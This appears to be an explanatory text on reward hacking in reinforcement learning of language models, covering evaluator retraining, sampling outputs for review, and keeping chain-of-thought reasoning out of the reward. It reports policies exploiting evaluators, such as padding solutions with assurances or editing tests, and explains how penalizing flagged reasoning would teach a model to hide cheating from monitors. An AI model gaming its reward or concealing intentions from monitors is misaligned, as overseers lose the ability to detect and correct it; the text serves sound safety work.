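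In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, using accuracy on problems with known answers to decide when to stop training avoided the collapse. The paper notes that this does not fix the evaluator's flaw. The policy could still learn to exploit it if trained further with the same evaluator.

### Retraining the evaluator

The trainer can instead update the evaluator to recognize the policy's latest exploits. This involves pausing the run, sampling new outputs, getting reliable labels for them, and retraining the evaluator on a mixture of old and new examples before resuming. The old examples matter because an evaluator trained only on recent outputs may stop recognizing earlier exploits.

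Updating the evaluator during a run can take many hours of human labeling. Suppose the trainer pauses a 1,000-step run four times, and people compare 2,000 pairs of emails at each pause. At one minute per pair, the comparisons take about 133 hours. Each new evaluator also changes the reward scale, so the trainer can't directly compare rewards from before and after a pause.

Damani and colleagues trained a discriminator in 2026 that nearly eliminated cheating on puzzles. Nobody has to label its training data, because the trainer already knows which texts came from the policy and which were demonstrations. But the discriminator rewards resemblance to the demonstrations, which may not be the quality the designer wants.

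Changing an evaluator's parameters doesn't prevent exploitation if the evaluator learns nothing new about which outputs are good. When *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* used the policy's current parameters for judging, the evaluator changed at every update, but no update taught it which answers were right. Early in training, accuracy was about the same as with a frozen evaluator. With longer training, the policy learned to make the changing evaluator accept wrong answers.

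Giving the evaluator a few correct answers helped much more. For 10% of the training problems, the researchers showed the evaluator the right answer before asking whether the policy's answer was correct, and accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run. With right answers for only 1% of problems, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. The researchers suggest that the known answers kept the evaluator's judgments of correctness from drifting. That explanation may depend on the policy and evaluator sharing parameters, so right answers for 1% of problems might help less with a frozen evaluator.

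Emails have no answer key, so people would have to rate them. With the earlier budget of 64 drafts per step and 16 rewrites per draft, covering 1% of the drafts would take 10,240 ratings over 1,000 steps. Whether such ratings would work as well as exact answers is untested.

A designer can sometimes strengthen an evaluator once, before training. The 2025 emotional-speech experiment did this with human labels and deliberately misleading examples, and listeners preferred the result. This takes less work than repeated retraining, but it can't cover exploits that appear only later. With a commercial detector, the trainer can retrain only a local surrogate, so the detector's own errors remain.

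### Reading the outputs

Reading a model's outputs can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the curves showed accuracy falling while reward rose, and reading the outputs showed how this happened. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer and including phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

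Reading many outputs together also reveals repetition. Each email might look natural and score well on its own, but someone who reads 50 of them will see that they all open with the same joke. A person would also immediately notice the duplicated limbs that several image evaluators missed.

The number of texts to read depends on how common the problem is. If a pattern occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, a random sample of $m$ contains at least one case with probability

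$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

A random sample of 50 emails has a 92% chance of including at least one example of a pattern found in 5% of outputs, but only a 39% chance if the pattern is in 1%. Reviewers should also read the highest-scoring emails, where overrated texts are concentrated, and those on which the training and held-out evaluators disagree most. They still need the random sample to estimate how common a problem is, because the selected emails aren't representative.

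Readers also need to see the original draft, or they may not notice that a fluent rewrite has changed the day of a meeting. They should compare emails from before and after training without knowing which is which, because someone who expects exploitation may see it where there is none. Even with these precautions, people are poor at some judgments, such as recognizing the target style in the essay experiment by Liu, Agarwal and May.

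### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before giving an answer. This text can reveal exploitation that the answer conceals, for instance if the model writes that it will change a test instead of fixing the program. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

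If an evaluator scores the reasoning, training favors reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reveals what the model is doing. The reasoning then stops being an independent check, as does any other signal included in the reward. For example, in the mathematics experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the evaluator read the entire solution, and the policy learned to fill it with assurances that the answer was right.

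In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety documentation that OpenAI, which published it, believes developers should complete before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, to keep models from evading those who monitor it.

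The rule is easy to break by accident. Graders had access to the chain of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI examined whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

Hiding the reasoning from the evaluator doesn't remove it from the update. If the model writes reasoning $c$ and then answer $a$, the score-function estimator multiplies the reward for the answer by

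$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

The first term raises the probability of whatever reasoning preceded a high-scoring answer, including a plan to cheat. But two passages of reasoning that lead to the same answer receive the same reward, so nothing directly favors reasoning that hides the plan.

The evaluator can't penalize cheating that only the policy's reasoning reveals. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and alert a person, who might then repair the faulty test or evaluator. If the trainer instead reduced the reward whenever the monitor flagged cheating, the policy could get a higher reward by cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.
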